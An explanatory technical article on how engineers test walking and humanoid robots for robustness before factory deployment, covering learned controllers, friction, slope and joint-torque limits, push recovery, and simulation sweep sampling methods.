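# Robustness Testing of Legged and Humanoid Robots Before Factory Deployment

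## Walking robots, learned controllers and what a robustness test measures

A legged robot moves on jointed legs instead of wheels or tracks. Two kinds now work in factories and warehouses: quadrupeds, which have four legs, and humanoids, which have a torso, arms and usually two legs. In a study of the standards that humanoids need, the engineering association IEEE (2025) put the average model at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, so a falling humanoid weighs about as much as a falling adult. Most of these robots walk using a program called a controller, or policy, which turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. The controller is often a trained neural network.

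Before a legged or humanoid robot starts work in a factory, engineers test how it copes when conditions change. They make the floor slippery, tilt it, weaken a joint or shove the robot, and record what happens. Each deliberate change is called a perturbation. Robustness is how far conditions can depart from normal before the robot fails its task or falls.

A humanoid robot in a factory might have to lift a tote (a plastic bin for parts and parcels) from a rack, carry it across a concrete floor and up a short ramp, and set it on a conveyor, on a route where a forklift has leaked oil. The robot may have made the trip many times on a clean laboratory floor, but the plant's managers want to know whether it will keep doing so in the plant.

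### Why cutting the power can make things worse

The usual response to a fault in an ordinary industrial arm is to cut the power. Brakes lock the joints, bolts hold the base to the floor, and the arm stays where it was. A walking robot is not bolted down, and a biped spends part of every step tipping, with its centre of mass outside the area under its feet. It stays up because the next foot lands in time, so freezing it at that point makes it fall.

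IEEE concludes that engineers must assume a humanoid's locked pose is unstable, even with every joint braked. The draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* calls the underlying property "actively controlled stability". Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article, adds that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Quadrupeds have the same problem. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the programmers' documentation for the four-legged Spot, warns that an abrupt power cut makes the robot drop, and recommends a stop that lets it settle first. But settling requires a working controller and enough time, which the tote carrier may not have with one foot already sliding on the oil.

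The controller is therefore part of the safety equipment, which makes it hard to certify. Engineers usually rate safety equipment by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. But as IEEE points out, a balancing robot can fall with every part working, because the outcome depends on what the robot was doing and what it was standing on. An hourly failure rate for the knee motors, for example, does not measure the risk of slipping on oil.

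### From sensors to joint commands

*Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole control loop of a humanoid called the Booster T1. The robot's neural network receives 47 numbers fifty times a second. An inertial sensor supplies the body's rate of rotation and the direction of gravity, and the motors supply the angle and speed of 12 joints. The other inputs are the commanded speed and turning rate, a clock signal that paces the steps, and the network's previous output.

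The network then produces 12 offsets, which the software adds to a default pose to get a target angle for each joint. A faster control circuit on the motor driver turns each target into a torque:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's angle, q̇ is its speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. The motor applies more torque the further the joint is from its target, and the speed term damps the motion so that the joint does not swing past the target.

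The controller's 47 inputs include no measurement of the floor. A tote carrier with this controller would detect oil only once a foot began to slide, and the tote's weight only through the movement of its own joints and trunk. Even so, the T1 walked on a 10-degree slope it could not see, and it regained a steady gait within a few steps after being struck by a 10-kilogram weight released from a metre away. Delay also matters. Wang and colleagues measured 9 to 12 milliseconds between sending a command and the joint's first movement, about half the interval between the controller's decisions.

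Some controllers involve no learning. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used one as a comparison, the controller that Boston Dynamics supplies for its Atlas R1 humanoid. It plans footsteps and follows them by model predictive control, repeatedly solving equations of motion for the next few moments and picking the best commands. Testers can treat controllers with and without learning alike, since they judge what the robot does.

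### Training in a simulator

Engineers train a learned controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. They build a model of the robot in a physics simulator and let an untrained network control it. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. In Wang and colleagues' scoring scheme, the robot gains points for moving at the commanded speed and lifting its feet in rhythm. It loses points for high torques, a tilted trunk and feet that slide when they should be planted. If the body sinks too low, the attempt ends and the robot can earn no more points from it.

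All this happens in simulation because training takes so many attempts. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, ran 4,096 simulated copies of TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid, in parallel and collected about 983 million samples. At 125 commands a second, one physical robot would need 91 days of nonstop practice, including falls, to collect as many. Simulated training now takes little computing. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a quadruped to walk on flat ground in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

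The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves physically. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, trace it to the robot model, the ground, the sensors and the simulator's arithmetic. Simulated motors often deliver exactly the torque the controller requests, while real motors respond late and are limited by voltage and heat. Simulated floors are mostly rigid and flat, and simulated sensors can be perfect. For a biped, a small error in the friction or stiffness of a contact can shift the timing of a step enough to destabilize a gait that worked in simulation.

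The standard remedy is domain randomization. During training, engineers draw friction, mass and motor strength at random from ranges instead of using a single estimate for each, so the controller has to work across those ranges. If the ranges include the values for the real robot and floor, the controller should transfer without further training. For the coefficient of friction (the largest sideways force a contact can bear, divided by the force pressing it together), *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists a training range of 0.3 to 1.6 for a foot that is not yet sliding. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), which uses another humanoid, lists 0.4 to 1.1. An oil patch with a coefficient of 0.2 would be outside both ranges.

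Making every training range very wide reduces the controller's performance. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a controller trained over very wide ranges crouched deeply and walked on its knees, which kept its centre of mass low. That gait might well help a tote-carrying robot cope with an oily floor, but it would make the robot unsellable.

### Training on variation, testing on variation

Domain randomization and robustness testing both vary conditions such as friction or load while a simulated robot walks. Domain randomization does this during training to shape the controller, whereas robustness testing does it to find where a fixed controller fails. If testers draw their conditions from the training ranges, they mostly learn whether the training worked, and a high score is weak evidence of how the robot will perform on floors outside those ranges.

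Cha and colleagues measured the difference. Their ordinary domain-randomized controller succeeded in 94.1 percent of 2,048 simulated runs within its training ranges, and in 89.5 percent after they widened the ranges by a tenth. That is a modest drop for a modest step. (The friction in the wider test ran from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal. The paper calls this well outside the training bounds, but its own list of settings has this controller training on 0.6 to 1.4.)

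The controller failed when the tests changed conditions that had never varied in training. The tests used three versions of the controller, each trained from a different random start. With springiness added to the joints, two versions fell and the third made no forward progress. On soft, uneven simulated ground with altered feet, all three fell within six seconds. On the real TOCABI robot, every version tested fell on a gym mat six centimetres thick.

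A condition can lie outside the training in two ways. Its value may be beyond the trained range, such as a friction coefficient of 0.2 when training went no lower than 0.3. Or the quantity may be missing from training, because nobody thought of it or because the simulator has no setting for it. Widening the ranges doesn't help with a missing quantity, and a test built on the same simulator will probably miss it too.

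Naik and colleagues saw something similar on a real quadruped, the Unitree Go2. On flat ground in an indoor yard built to resemble the Moon, a controller trained without randomization did about as well as two trained with it. When the robot had to walk across the side of an incline, the controller without randomization, which had trained only on flat ground, fell in nine trials out of ten. A controller trained with varied friction, also on flat ground, fell in some trials and got across in others, so training with varied friction gave partial protection on the incline. Tests on flat ground alone would have rated these controllers about equal. In a separate test on wet vinyl, the robot fell in three trials of ten under a controller trained with fixed friction and in none under the controller trained with varied friction. Ten trials per controller is weak evidence for the difference on vinyl,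 but the incline result is much less likely to be due to chance.

### What testers change and what they record

The table lists the main perturbations, what each might mean for the tote carrier, and a range that engineers have used in training.

| Perturbation | For the tote carrier | A range used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The oil patch | Coefficient 0.4 to 1.1 (*Loco-Loco-RL*) |
| Slope | The ramp | 0 to 20 degrees, in stages (Naik and colleagues) |
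| Load | A full tote held in front of the body | 1 kg lighter to 2 kg heavier at the trunk (*HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*) |
| Joint condition | A knee motor that has run hot all shift | Motor strength 20 percent either way (Cha and colleagues) |
| Pushes | A bump from a passing cart | Sudden velocity change of up to 0.5 m/s (Cha and colleagues) |
| Sensor noise and delay | A drifting inertial sensor, a slow data link | Delay of 0 to 20 milliseconds (Wang and colleagues) |

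Some of these ranges are narrow compared with what the robot will face on the job. A full tote can easily weigh more than two kilograms, and its weight is on the arms rather than the trunk. A faulty joint may be weak, stiff, loose, overheated, slow to respond or locked, and training with a slightly weak motor prepares a controller poorly for a locked knee.

Pushes are hard to compare between studies because some apply a force and others change the robot's velocity directly. Zhang and colleagues pushed a simulated Atlas R1 with a steady force for 0.2 seconds, and their controller withstood up to 1,400 newtons in some directions, an impulse of 280 newton-seconds. Other studies reset the velocity of the robot's body, as in the table. Converting between the two measures requires the robot's mass and an assumption about how the push spreads through its joints.

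The most obvious thing to record is whether the robot fell, but the test needs a definition of a fall. Zhang and colleagues counted a fall on Atlas R1 when the torso tilted more than 30 degrees forward, backward or sideways, or dropped below 40 percent of its standing height. Under a stricter threshold, some of their recoveries would count as falls. The unit of counting matters just as much. *Beyond Domain Randomization* reports success as the share of walking segments completed without failure. If a trip has ten segments and the robot falls in the last one, the success rate is 90 percent by segment and zero by trip.

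Counting only falls also misses robots that stay upright but don't finish the task. After Naik and colleagues trained a controller on slopes, the quadruped either crossed the incline or stopped partway without falling, possibly because training had penalized falls. Testers therefore record task completion separately. They also record speed error, the difference between commanded and actual speed, and slip, which is how far or how fast a planted foot slides.

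The remaining group is near-failures, such as a foot scuffing the ground in mid-swing, a stumble, a wide sway or a motor reaching its torque limit. They happen more often than falls, so a short test can collect some. The example tests that IEEE proposes include counts of stumbles, sway angle and the time a robot takes to recover its balance. It is unclear how reliably near-failures predict later falls, and this may differ from robot to robot.

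Engineers can study the tote carrier's trip in several ways. A calculation from the friction and angle of the ramp gives limits that no controller can exceed. A simulation sweep repeats the trip thousands of times with different floors and loads to map the failure boundary, where the robot goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. Adversarial search uses an optimizer to find the worst case, perhaps a light shove just as one foot lands on the oil. Physical tests put the robot on a slippery plate, and statistics determine how much confidence ten crossings without a failure justify. Paired comparisons run the same crossing in simulation and on hardware to see whether the robot fails in the same way. Workplace records count falls and interventions, the occasions when a person had to step in, over months of shifts. Standards specify which of these tests a manufacturer must run and what counts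 as a pass. The main weakness is predictive validity, meaning how well a test result predicts what happens in the plant. According to IEEE, nobody has yet proved that a humanoid that does well on predefined tests will also do well at real work.

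## Calculating the limits set by friction, slope and joint strength

Engineers can predict some falls without a simulator. If the floor cannot supply the sideways force a step requires, the foot slides whatever the controller commands. If a knee motor is too weak for its load, the knee gives way. A robot that exceeds any of these limits must fail, but one that stays within them all may still fall for other reasons.

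The numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source. They describe a robot that carries totes, with a mass of 66 kilograms, IEEE's figure for the average humanoid, and a centre of mass 1 metre above the floor.

### When a foot slips

The floor pushes back on a planted foot. Part of that push, the normal force N, acts at right angles to the surface, and the rest, F, acts along it. In the standard model of dry friction, the foot stays put as long as

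F ≤ μN

where μ is the coefficient of friction. The ratio F/N is the tangent of the angle between the floor's push and the perpendicular, so the condition limits only the direction of the push. With a coefficient of 0.30, the push can lean up to 16.7 degrees from the perpendicular. Engineers call the set of permitted directions the friction cone.

Now stand the robot on a slope of angle α. Its weight mg has a part mg sin α along the slope and a part mg cos α into it, and the floor has to balance both. The ratio is tan α, so the robot can stand only if

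tan α ≤ μ

*An Efficient Paradigm for Feasibility Guarantees in Legged Locomotion* (2020) gives the same rule as a maximum ramp angle. The mass cancels, so carrying a full tote does not make a standing robot more likely to slide. Shifting weight between feet on the same surface doesn't help, because if every foot's force is inside the friction cone, so is their sum. Just standing on the 10-degree slope that the Booster T1 walked on requires a friction coefficient of 0.18. On an oil patch with a coefficient of 0.20, the maximum angle is 11.3 degrees.

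Real robots can fail well below this limit. In *Walking on Roofs*, Dettmar and Roennau (2026) measured enough friction to hold a quadruped on roof tiles at about 49 degrees, but the standing robot lost its balance at about 28 degrees.

### Walking on a slope

Walking needs more friction than standing because the legs push at an angle. The usual simplified model, the linear inverted pendulum, treats the robot as a point mass moving at constant height on a massless leg. The floor's force on the foot therefore points straight at the mass. Pratt, Carff and colleagues show in *Capture Point* that the friction coefficient needed on level ground is x/z₀, where x is the horizontal distance from the foot to the mass and z₀ is the height of the mass.

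With steps of 40 centimetres, the foot is at most 20 centimetres ahead of or behind the body. At that distance, the foot's push against the ground leans 11.3 degrees from vertical, so the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.20 on level ground. *Pattern Generation for Walking on Slippery Terrains* (2017) uses the same model to show that longer and faster steps need more friction. A robot that moved slowly enough to keep its weight over its foot would need no friction on level ground.

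On a ramp, the perpendicular to the surface tilts downhill. If the floor's push on the foot leans uphill, the angle between the two is the slope angle plus the push's lean from vertical, and the friction coefficient must be at least the tangent of that sum. With a lean of 11.3°, a 5-degree ramp requires tan 16.3°, or 0.29, and a 6-degree ramp requires tan 17.3°, or 0.31. A coefficient of 0.30 is therefore ample on level ground, barely enough at 5 degrees and too low at 6. A robot standing still on the 6-degree ramp would need only 0.11.

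The risk of slipping is greatest when the push leans uphill, because its angle then adds to the slope's. This happens as the rear foot drives the body forward on the way up, and as the front foot lands on the way down. At the opposite end of each step the angles subtract, and the 6-degree ramp needs a friction coefficient of only 0.09. A test that only sends the robot up the ramp therefore misses the risky landing on the way down.

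Shorter steps would prevent slipping. On the 6-degree ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.30, shortening each step from 40 centimetres to about 38 is enough. If the same ramp were oily, with a coefficient of 0.20, the steps would have to shrink to about 19 centimetres.

### Where a pushed robot has to step

The same pendulum shows how a robot can recover from a shove. Since the body's height is constant, the vertical force from the floor equals the weight, mg, and the horizontal force is mg·x/z₀. Dividing by the mass gives

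ẍ = (g/z₀)x

where x is now the body's position measured from the foot. A body that has moved past the foot accelerates away from it, which is what falling means here. A body still approaching the foot slows down. Multiplying both sides by the speed and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the step:

E = ½ẋ² − (g/2z₀)x²

If E is positive, an approaching body passes over the foot and keeps going. If E is negative, it stops short and falls back. At zero it comes to rest exactly above the foot. Setting E to zero gives the distance ahead of the body at which the foot must land, for a body moving at speed v:

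x = v√(z₀/g)

Pratt and colleagues call this spot the capture point. Suppose the tote carrier is standing without its tote when somebody pushes it with a force of 165 newtons for 0.2 seconds. That impulse of 33 newton-seconds gives the 66-kilogram robot a speed of 0.5 metres per second. With the body at a height z₀ of 1 metre, √(z₀/g) is 0.32 seconds, so the capture point moves about 0.16 metres.

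If the spot where the robot must put its weight to stop is still under the planted foot, the robot can recover by shifting pressure towards its toes. Otherwise it has to step. If the spot is beyond the reach of the swinging leg, one step won't stop the robot, though several might. In *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, Koolen (2011) classifies a robot's state by whether it can stop within a given number of steps.

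A recovery step also needs enough friction to keep the foot from sliding. On level ground, a step that lands 0.16 metres ahead with the body 1 metre up needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.16, which the oil patch can provide. If the same push sends the robot down a 6-degree ramp, the step needs at least 0.27, and the foot slides on oil.

Crouching with the body at 0.7 metres shortens the recovery step to 0.13 metres but raises the required friction coefficient to 0.19. A crouch therefore helps on an oily floor only if the robot also moves more slowly or takes shorter steps.

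Robots can also recover by lunging or swinging their arms. Pratt and colleagues model this by adding a flywheel to the pendulum, which widens the capture point into a region and gives the robot some choice of where to step. But the swing changes the angle of the force from the floor, and a very sudden swing makes the foot slip. A robot holding a tote also can't swing its arms much.

### What the knee has to hold

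The torque at a joint is the force times the lever arm, which is the shortest distance from the joint to the line along which the force acts. The robot and a 5-kilogram tote together weigh about 700 newtons. If the robot stands on one leg with its knee 15 centimetres from the line along which the floor pushes on the foot, the knee motor must supply 700 × 0.15, or 105 newton-metres. A motor rated at 120 newton-metres can do this, but if it drops to 80 percent of its strength, it can supply only 96 and the knee folds.

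Straightening the leg until the lever arm is 13 centimetres reduces the required torque to 91 newton-metres, so the weakened motor can hold the load again. A robot that walks with bent knees may therefore fall after a motor fault that one walking upright could withstand.

A leg's Jacobian, a matrix of lever arms, converts a force at the foot into a torque at each joint. *Feasible Region* (Orsolino, Focchi and colleagues, 2019) uses it to calculate where a robot can put its centre of mass without slipping, tipping over or overloading a joint. A position that avoids slipping and tipping can still require more torque than the motors can produce. The calculation takes about 15 milliseconds, which is fast enough to replan steps during a walk. The quadruped HyQ used it to cross moderate obstacles while carrying an extra 10 kilograms. However, the calculation assumes slow movement, so it omits the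 torque that a fast gait needs to accelerate the body.

### Heat, wear and delay

Heat reduces the torque a joint can sustain. The heat generated in a motor's windings grows with the square of torque, so 20 percent more torque makes 44 percent more heat. The windings' resistance also rises with temperature. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to the Unitree Go2 quadruped in which windings at 85°C give off nearly a quarter more heat than windings at 25°C for the same torque.

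The Go2 shuts down when any of its 12 motors reaches about 86°C. Carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second, it lasted 19 minutes under an ordinary learned controller. Ségas and colleagues trained another controller to keep the hottest motors cool, and with it the robot walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, although the room was four degrees warmer. The robot crouched under the ordinary controller but stood on straighter legs under the heat-saving one, which shortened the lever arm. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another quadruped, the Unitree A1. A knee overheated after about 7 minutes with a 3-kilogram load, and a controller that held the body higher avoided this.

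Short tests miss this failure. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts warms a motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds but by roughly 20 degrees in the long run. Both of their controllers would have passed a ten-minute trial with the 5-kilogram load.

Damping is resistance that grows with a joint's speed. If a knee loses 5 newton-metres of torque for each radian per second, then straightening at 4 radians per second uses up 20 newton-metres. That leaves the healthy 120 newton-metre motor with 100, which is less than the 105 it needs, so the knee can hold the load still but can't lift it at that speed.

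In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) estimate damping, dry friction and delay by suspending a robot, swinging its legs and adjusting a simulation until it matches the robot. They caution that damping in real drives often varies with operating conditions, which limits how far a single fitted value can be trusted.

Backlash is play between gear teeth. When a joint reverses direction, the motor turns through a small gap before the limb moves. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), which models such faults in simulation, notes that wear widens the gap. On the wheel-legged humanoid in *X2-N* (2026), backlash in a roll joint grew from about 5 arcminutes to about 50 after extended use. For a body 1 metre above the ankle, that increases sideways play from about 1.5 millimetres to 15. A foot 10 centimetres wide has 50 millimetres on either side of its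 centre line, so worn gears can use up nearly a third of the sideways margin before the robot is pushed.

A fall progresses further when the robot responds late. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) models the capture point as moving away from the foot's centre of pressure at a rate proportional to the distance between them. With the body 1 metre high, a delay of 20 milliseconds increases that distance by 6 percent, and a delay of 100 milliseconds increases it by 37 percent.

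The friction needed also depends on how long the leg takes to swing. If the recovery step lands 0.3 seconds after the 0.5 metre-per-second push, the body has sped up to 0.74 metres per second, assuming the planted foot does nothing to slow it. The foot must then land 0.24 metres ahead and needs a friction coefficient of 0.24. That is more than the oil patch provides, though the patch would have been enough for an instant step.

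*Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) shows that an inverted pendulum of length l under a standard feedback rule cannot be balanced if the delay exceeds √(2l/g), or 0.45 seconds for a length of 1 metre. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) notes that a body lower to the ground tolerates less delay. The T1's delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds is far below 0.45 seconds, but that limit assumes ideal settings and unlimited torque. Single joints can become unstable at much shorter delays. In the lower-leg model in *Hybrid leg compliance enables robots to operate with sensorimotor delays* (2021), a joint without a spring quickly approached instability as the delay grew, while a joint with a spring still moved smoothly with an added 20 milliseconds.

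### Why perturbations have to be tested together

Slope, oil, load, heat and delay all reduce the same small margins of friction, torque and time, so a robot can pass a test of each change separately and fail when two occur at once. The table combines the examples above, assuming the tote carrier bends its knees more on the ramp, which lengthens the lever arm from 13 to 15 centimetres. The coefficient of friction is 0.60 on the dry floor and 0.30 on the slippery floor.

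| Condition | Friction needed / available | Knee torque needed / available (N·m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, dry, healthy motor | 0.20 / 0.60 | 91 / 120 | Passes |
| Slippery floor only | 0.20 / 0.30 | 91 / 120 | Passes |
| 6-degree ramp only | 0.31 / 0.60 | 105 / 120 | Passes |
| Weak motor only | 0.20 / 0.60 | 91 / 96 | Passes |
| Ramp and slippery floor | 0.31 / 0.30 | 105 / 120 | Foot slips |
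| Ramp and weak motor | 0.31 / 0.60 | 105 / 96 | Knee folds |

A tester who changed one condition at a time would record four passes and no failures. But these conditions can occur together in a plant. A ramp will eventually get wet, and a motor is most likely to be hot and weak at the end of a shift spent climbing the ramp.

Adding a safety margin to each separate test is a poor substitute, because the changes do not always make each other worse. A heavier tote raises the knee torque but does not change the standing slope limit. It also makes the robot harder to shove. The 33 newton-second push gives a 71-kilogram robot a speed of 0.46 metres per second instead of 0.5.

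*Grounding the Three-Dimensional Divergent Component of Motion* (Schuller, Mesesan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of this argument. A planted foot can tilt, slide or twist, and preventing each of these restricts the forces that the robot may use. Recovering from a push adds a fourth restriction. The robot can begin to recover without losing its footing only if some force satisfies all four, and there may be no such force even when each restriction alone allows a wide range. Schuller and colleagues also point out that many push-recovery methods leave out the friction limit, so a controller may plan a step that needs more friction than the floor can provide.

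*Posture Control*, a proposal for humanoid balance tests from neurologists in Freiburg, makes a similar argument. It lists four basic disturbances (a tilting support, a sliding support, forces such as gravity, and contact forces such as pushes) and recommends combining outside disturbances with those the robot causes by moving. But it covers only standing balance, leaving out recovery steps and carried loads, which are much of the tote carrier's job.

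Six quantities at five levels each make 15,625 combinations. Testing them all is impractical, so engineers usually sample them in simulation. The calculations show which combinations are close to a limit.

### What the calculations leave out

The limits assume an ideal controller. On the slippery 6-degree ramp, a robot could keep its footing by shortening its steps slightly, but it would first have to detect that the floor was slippery. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) explains that this is difficult because the force at a foot depends on the coefficient of friction only while the foot is sliding. Until then, floors with coefficients of 0.32 and 0.60 produce the same readings. A blind controller will probably take its normal steps onto the ramp and react only after the robot starts to slip, which may be too late.

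The pendulum model also relies on a fixed point of contact between foot and floor, but real contacts shift when a foot rolls, lands on an edge or bounces. *RAIWAY* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-legged robot with large wheels in place of feet. The robot climbed a sharp-edged wooden step 16 centimetres high in all 20 attempts, but reached the top of a granite staircase with 15-centimetre steps in only 3 of 10. The staircase had ten steps, which gave the robot more chances to fail, but even counted individually, it climbed only 85 percent of them. A limit based on step height alone would have wrongly rated the granite steps as easier than the wooden one. Nam and colleagues attribute the failures to the granite's rounded edges and uneven surface, which gave the tyre tread nothing to catch on.

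The friction coefficient of a contaminated floor varies. For a rubber sole on oil, it depends on how thick the film is, how hard the foot presses and how fast the foot is already sliding. A foot can also carry oil onto a clean floor for several steps. Testers can account for some of this by using the lowest coefficient they measure, but that rules out floors the robot might manage.

Soft floors are harder to account for. When the robot presses with its toes to correct its balance, the toes sink and the foot tilts, so part of the correction is lost. The pendulum model has no term for sinking, so it could not have predicted TOCABI's falls on the gym mat.

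## Simulation sweeps over friction, slope and joint faults

A simulation sweep tests the actual controller rather than the ideal one assumed in the limits above. Engineers run the finished controller through the same simulated trip under many combinations of friction, slope, load and joint condition, and count the failures.

### Running a sweep

Engineers first choose which quantities to vary and over what range. For the tote carrier, they would start in the plant by measuring the friction of the dry concrete and the oil patch, the angle of the ramp, the weight of full totes and the temperature of the knee motors at the end of a shift. Each range should extend past the worst value they measure, because they cannot tell where failures begin from a sweep that has none.

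Past falls can also guide the choice of test conditions. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified six causes of humanoid falls from hardware experiments: sensor noise, outside forces, slips, trips, delays, and joints or masses that differ from the controller's model. It then reproduced these in simulation, one to three at a time, in proportions based on how often the causes had occurred together. The ranges used in training are a poor substitute. For example, the static friction coefficients that Zhang and colleagues used for Atlas R1 ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, which includes no slippery floors.

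Testers then pick combinations from the ranges and run several episodes of each, because the result of a single episode can depend on which foot reaches the oil first. They vary the robot's starting position, posture or point in its stride. They can also introduce a fault partway through a walk, as often happens with real faults. The test software in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) does this by changing the simulator's settings during a run to imitate motor shutdowns, loose joints, drifting sensors and falling battery voltage.

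Finally, the testers score each episode and calculate the success rate for each setting. The failure boundary is usually the line where that rate crosses 50 percent.

The simplest sweeps change one thing at a time. *SONIC-K1* (2026) tested a controller that makes a small humanoid copy recorded human movements, on 200 recordings per setting that were not used in training. The robot stayed up in at least 98 percent of runs with its motors at 70 percent strength and, in a separate test, with a 2-kilogram load. A friction coefficient of 0.2 lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points. Delay had a much larger effect, with the rate falling from 98.5 percent at 20 milliseconds to 56 percent at 40. Such a sweep takes little computation and helps engineers choose what to study next, but it doesn't show whether a 20-millisecond delay is still harmless on a slippery floor.

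### How many runs each sampling method needs

A grid tests every combination of a few chosen values. The grid below varies friction and slope for the tote carrier, using the pendulum formula for slipping instead of a simulator. The foot's greatest distance from the body during a trip averages 20 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres across trips. A trip fails if the step at that distance needs more friction than the floor provides. Each entry is the percentage of trips that succeed.

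| Friction coefficient | Level | 2° | 4° | 6° | 8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 99 | 75 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 49 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Nineteen of the 25 cells have success rates below 5 percent or above 95 percent. The boundary between success and failure runs diagonally through the other six. A tester who ran every cell 40 times would use 760 of the 1,000 runs on cells where the outcome is nearly certain.

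Boundary-focused sampling avoids much of that waste. If the tester starts with 8 runs per cell and then adds 40 to each of the six mixed cells, the total is 440 runs. However, the cell with a 90 percent success rate has a 42 percent chance of passing all eight of its first runs, which would make it look settled. Adding runs to the neighbours of mixed cells as well makes such a miss less likely.

Random sampling draws a new value of every quantity for each run. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly by cutting each range into as many slices as there are runs and drawing one value from each slice. With 25 runs, this gives 25 different friction values, while the grid has only five. Purely random draws would leave about nine of the 25 slices empty.

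The table compares the methods for friction and slope alone, and for six quantities at five levels each. For the random and Latin hypercube methods, it gives the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one run in a particular cell, such as the steepest ramp with the slipperiest floor.

| Method | Two quantities (25 cells) | Six quantities (15,625 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 40 runs per cell | 1,000 | 625,000 |
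| Random, one run in a particular cell | 74 | about 47,000 |
| Latin hypercube, one run in a particular cell | 60 | about 47,000 |
| Boundary-focused, 8 runs per cell plus 40 in mixed cells | 440 | 125,000, plus 40 per mixed cell |

The Latin hypercube loses its advantage because it guarantees even coverage of each quantity but not of their combinations. If the tester only wants the overall success rate, random sampling needs far fewer runs. A thousand are enough to estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points, however many quantities vary.

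Testers can also skip cases that mirror others. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested a quadruped with a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg and two failed hind legs, and left out the right-hand equivalents. This works on symmetrical ground, but when the robot crosses a slope sideways, a weak downhill leg and a weak uphill leg need separate tests.

### ROBOGATE's two-stage search for the boundary

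*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used two-stage sampling on industrial arms doing pick-and-place tasks. It did not test walking robots, but the sampling method would work for any task that either succeeds or fails.

Kim varied eight quantities for the Franka Panda, an arm with a two-fingered gripper: friction (0.05 to 1.2), the object's mass (0.05 to 2 kilograms), size, shape, balance and placement, errors in joint position, and the number of obstacles. In the first stage, Kim used Latin hypercube sampling for 10,000 runs with the Panda and another 10,000 with the UR5e, an arm with a suction gripper. For the second stage, Kim divided the range of each continuous quantity into ten bins and kept the stretch where the Panda succeeded in 30 to 70 percent of runs. Kim then did another 10,000 Panda runs in the region where the kept ranges overlapped, sampling heavy, slippery objects more often. All 30,000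 runs took under 14 hours on one workstation.

The Panda succeeded in 33.3 percent of first-stage runs and 63.9 percent of second-stage runs. But narrowing each range separately produces a box-shaped region, which fits a diagonal boundary badly. In the tote carrier's grid, Kim's rule would keep friction coefficients of 0.25 and 0.30 and slopes of 4 and 6 degrees, covering only three of the six mixed cells. Something similar may have happened in ROBOGATE, where Kim puts the second stage's coverage of the boundary zone at 31.1 percent, below the 40 percent or so expected from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges.

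Kim then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns conditions into a probability of success. With friction μ and mass m in kilograms, the version for those two quantities is

log(P / (1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

where P is the probability of success. The last term captures the way weight and slipperiness make each other worse. At a probability of one half the left side is zero, so the boundary is

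μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43 for even odds of success, and a 1-kilogram object needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match the equation.) Above about 1.4 kilograms, no friction coefficient in the tested range gives even odds.

A 50 percent success rate is too low a standard for deployment. Kim suggests a friction coefficient above 0.49 as an operating limit, but the Panda succeeds only half the time at that value, and ROBOGATE's pass mark is 92 percent. By the formula, the Panda needs a coefficient of 1.11 to reach 92 percent with a 0.1-kilogram object. A walking robot may fall when it fails, so a useful limit for it would be closer to 99 percent success than to 50.

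A fuller risk model, using all eight quantities, had an AUC of 0.780. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model fitted to uniform samples scored 0.754. Kim presents this as a comparison at 20,000 runs each, but also gives 0.754 as the score for the first stage alone, which had 10,000 Panda runs. Some of the gain may therefore come from having twice the data. The 0.760 score for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate. It is plausible that sampling in two stages helps, but ROBOGATE provides little evidence for it.

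The type of failure also changed with friction. The Panda's failures were mostly timeouts at low friction, when objects kept slipping, and mostly collisions with obstacles when friction was above about 0.77. These problems need different fixes, so a sweep should record how the robot failed as well as whether it did.

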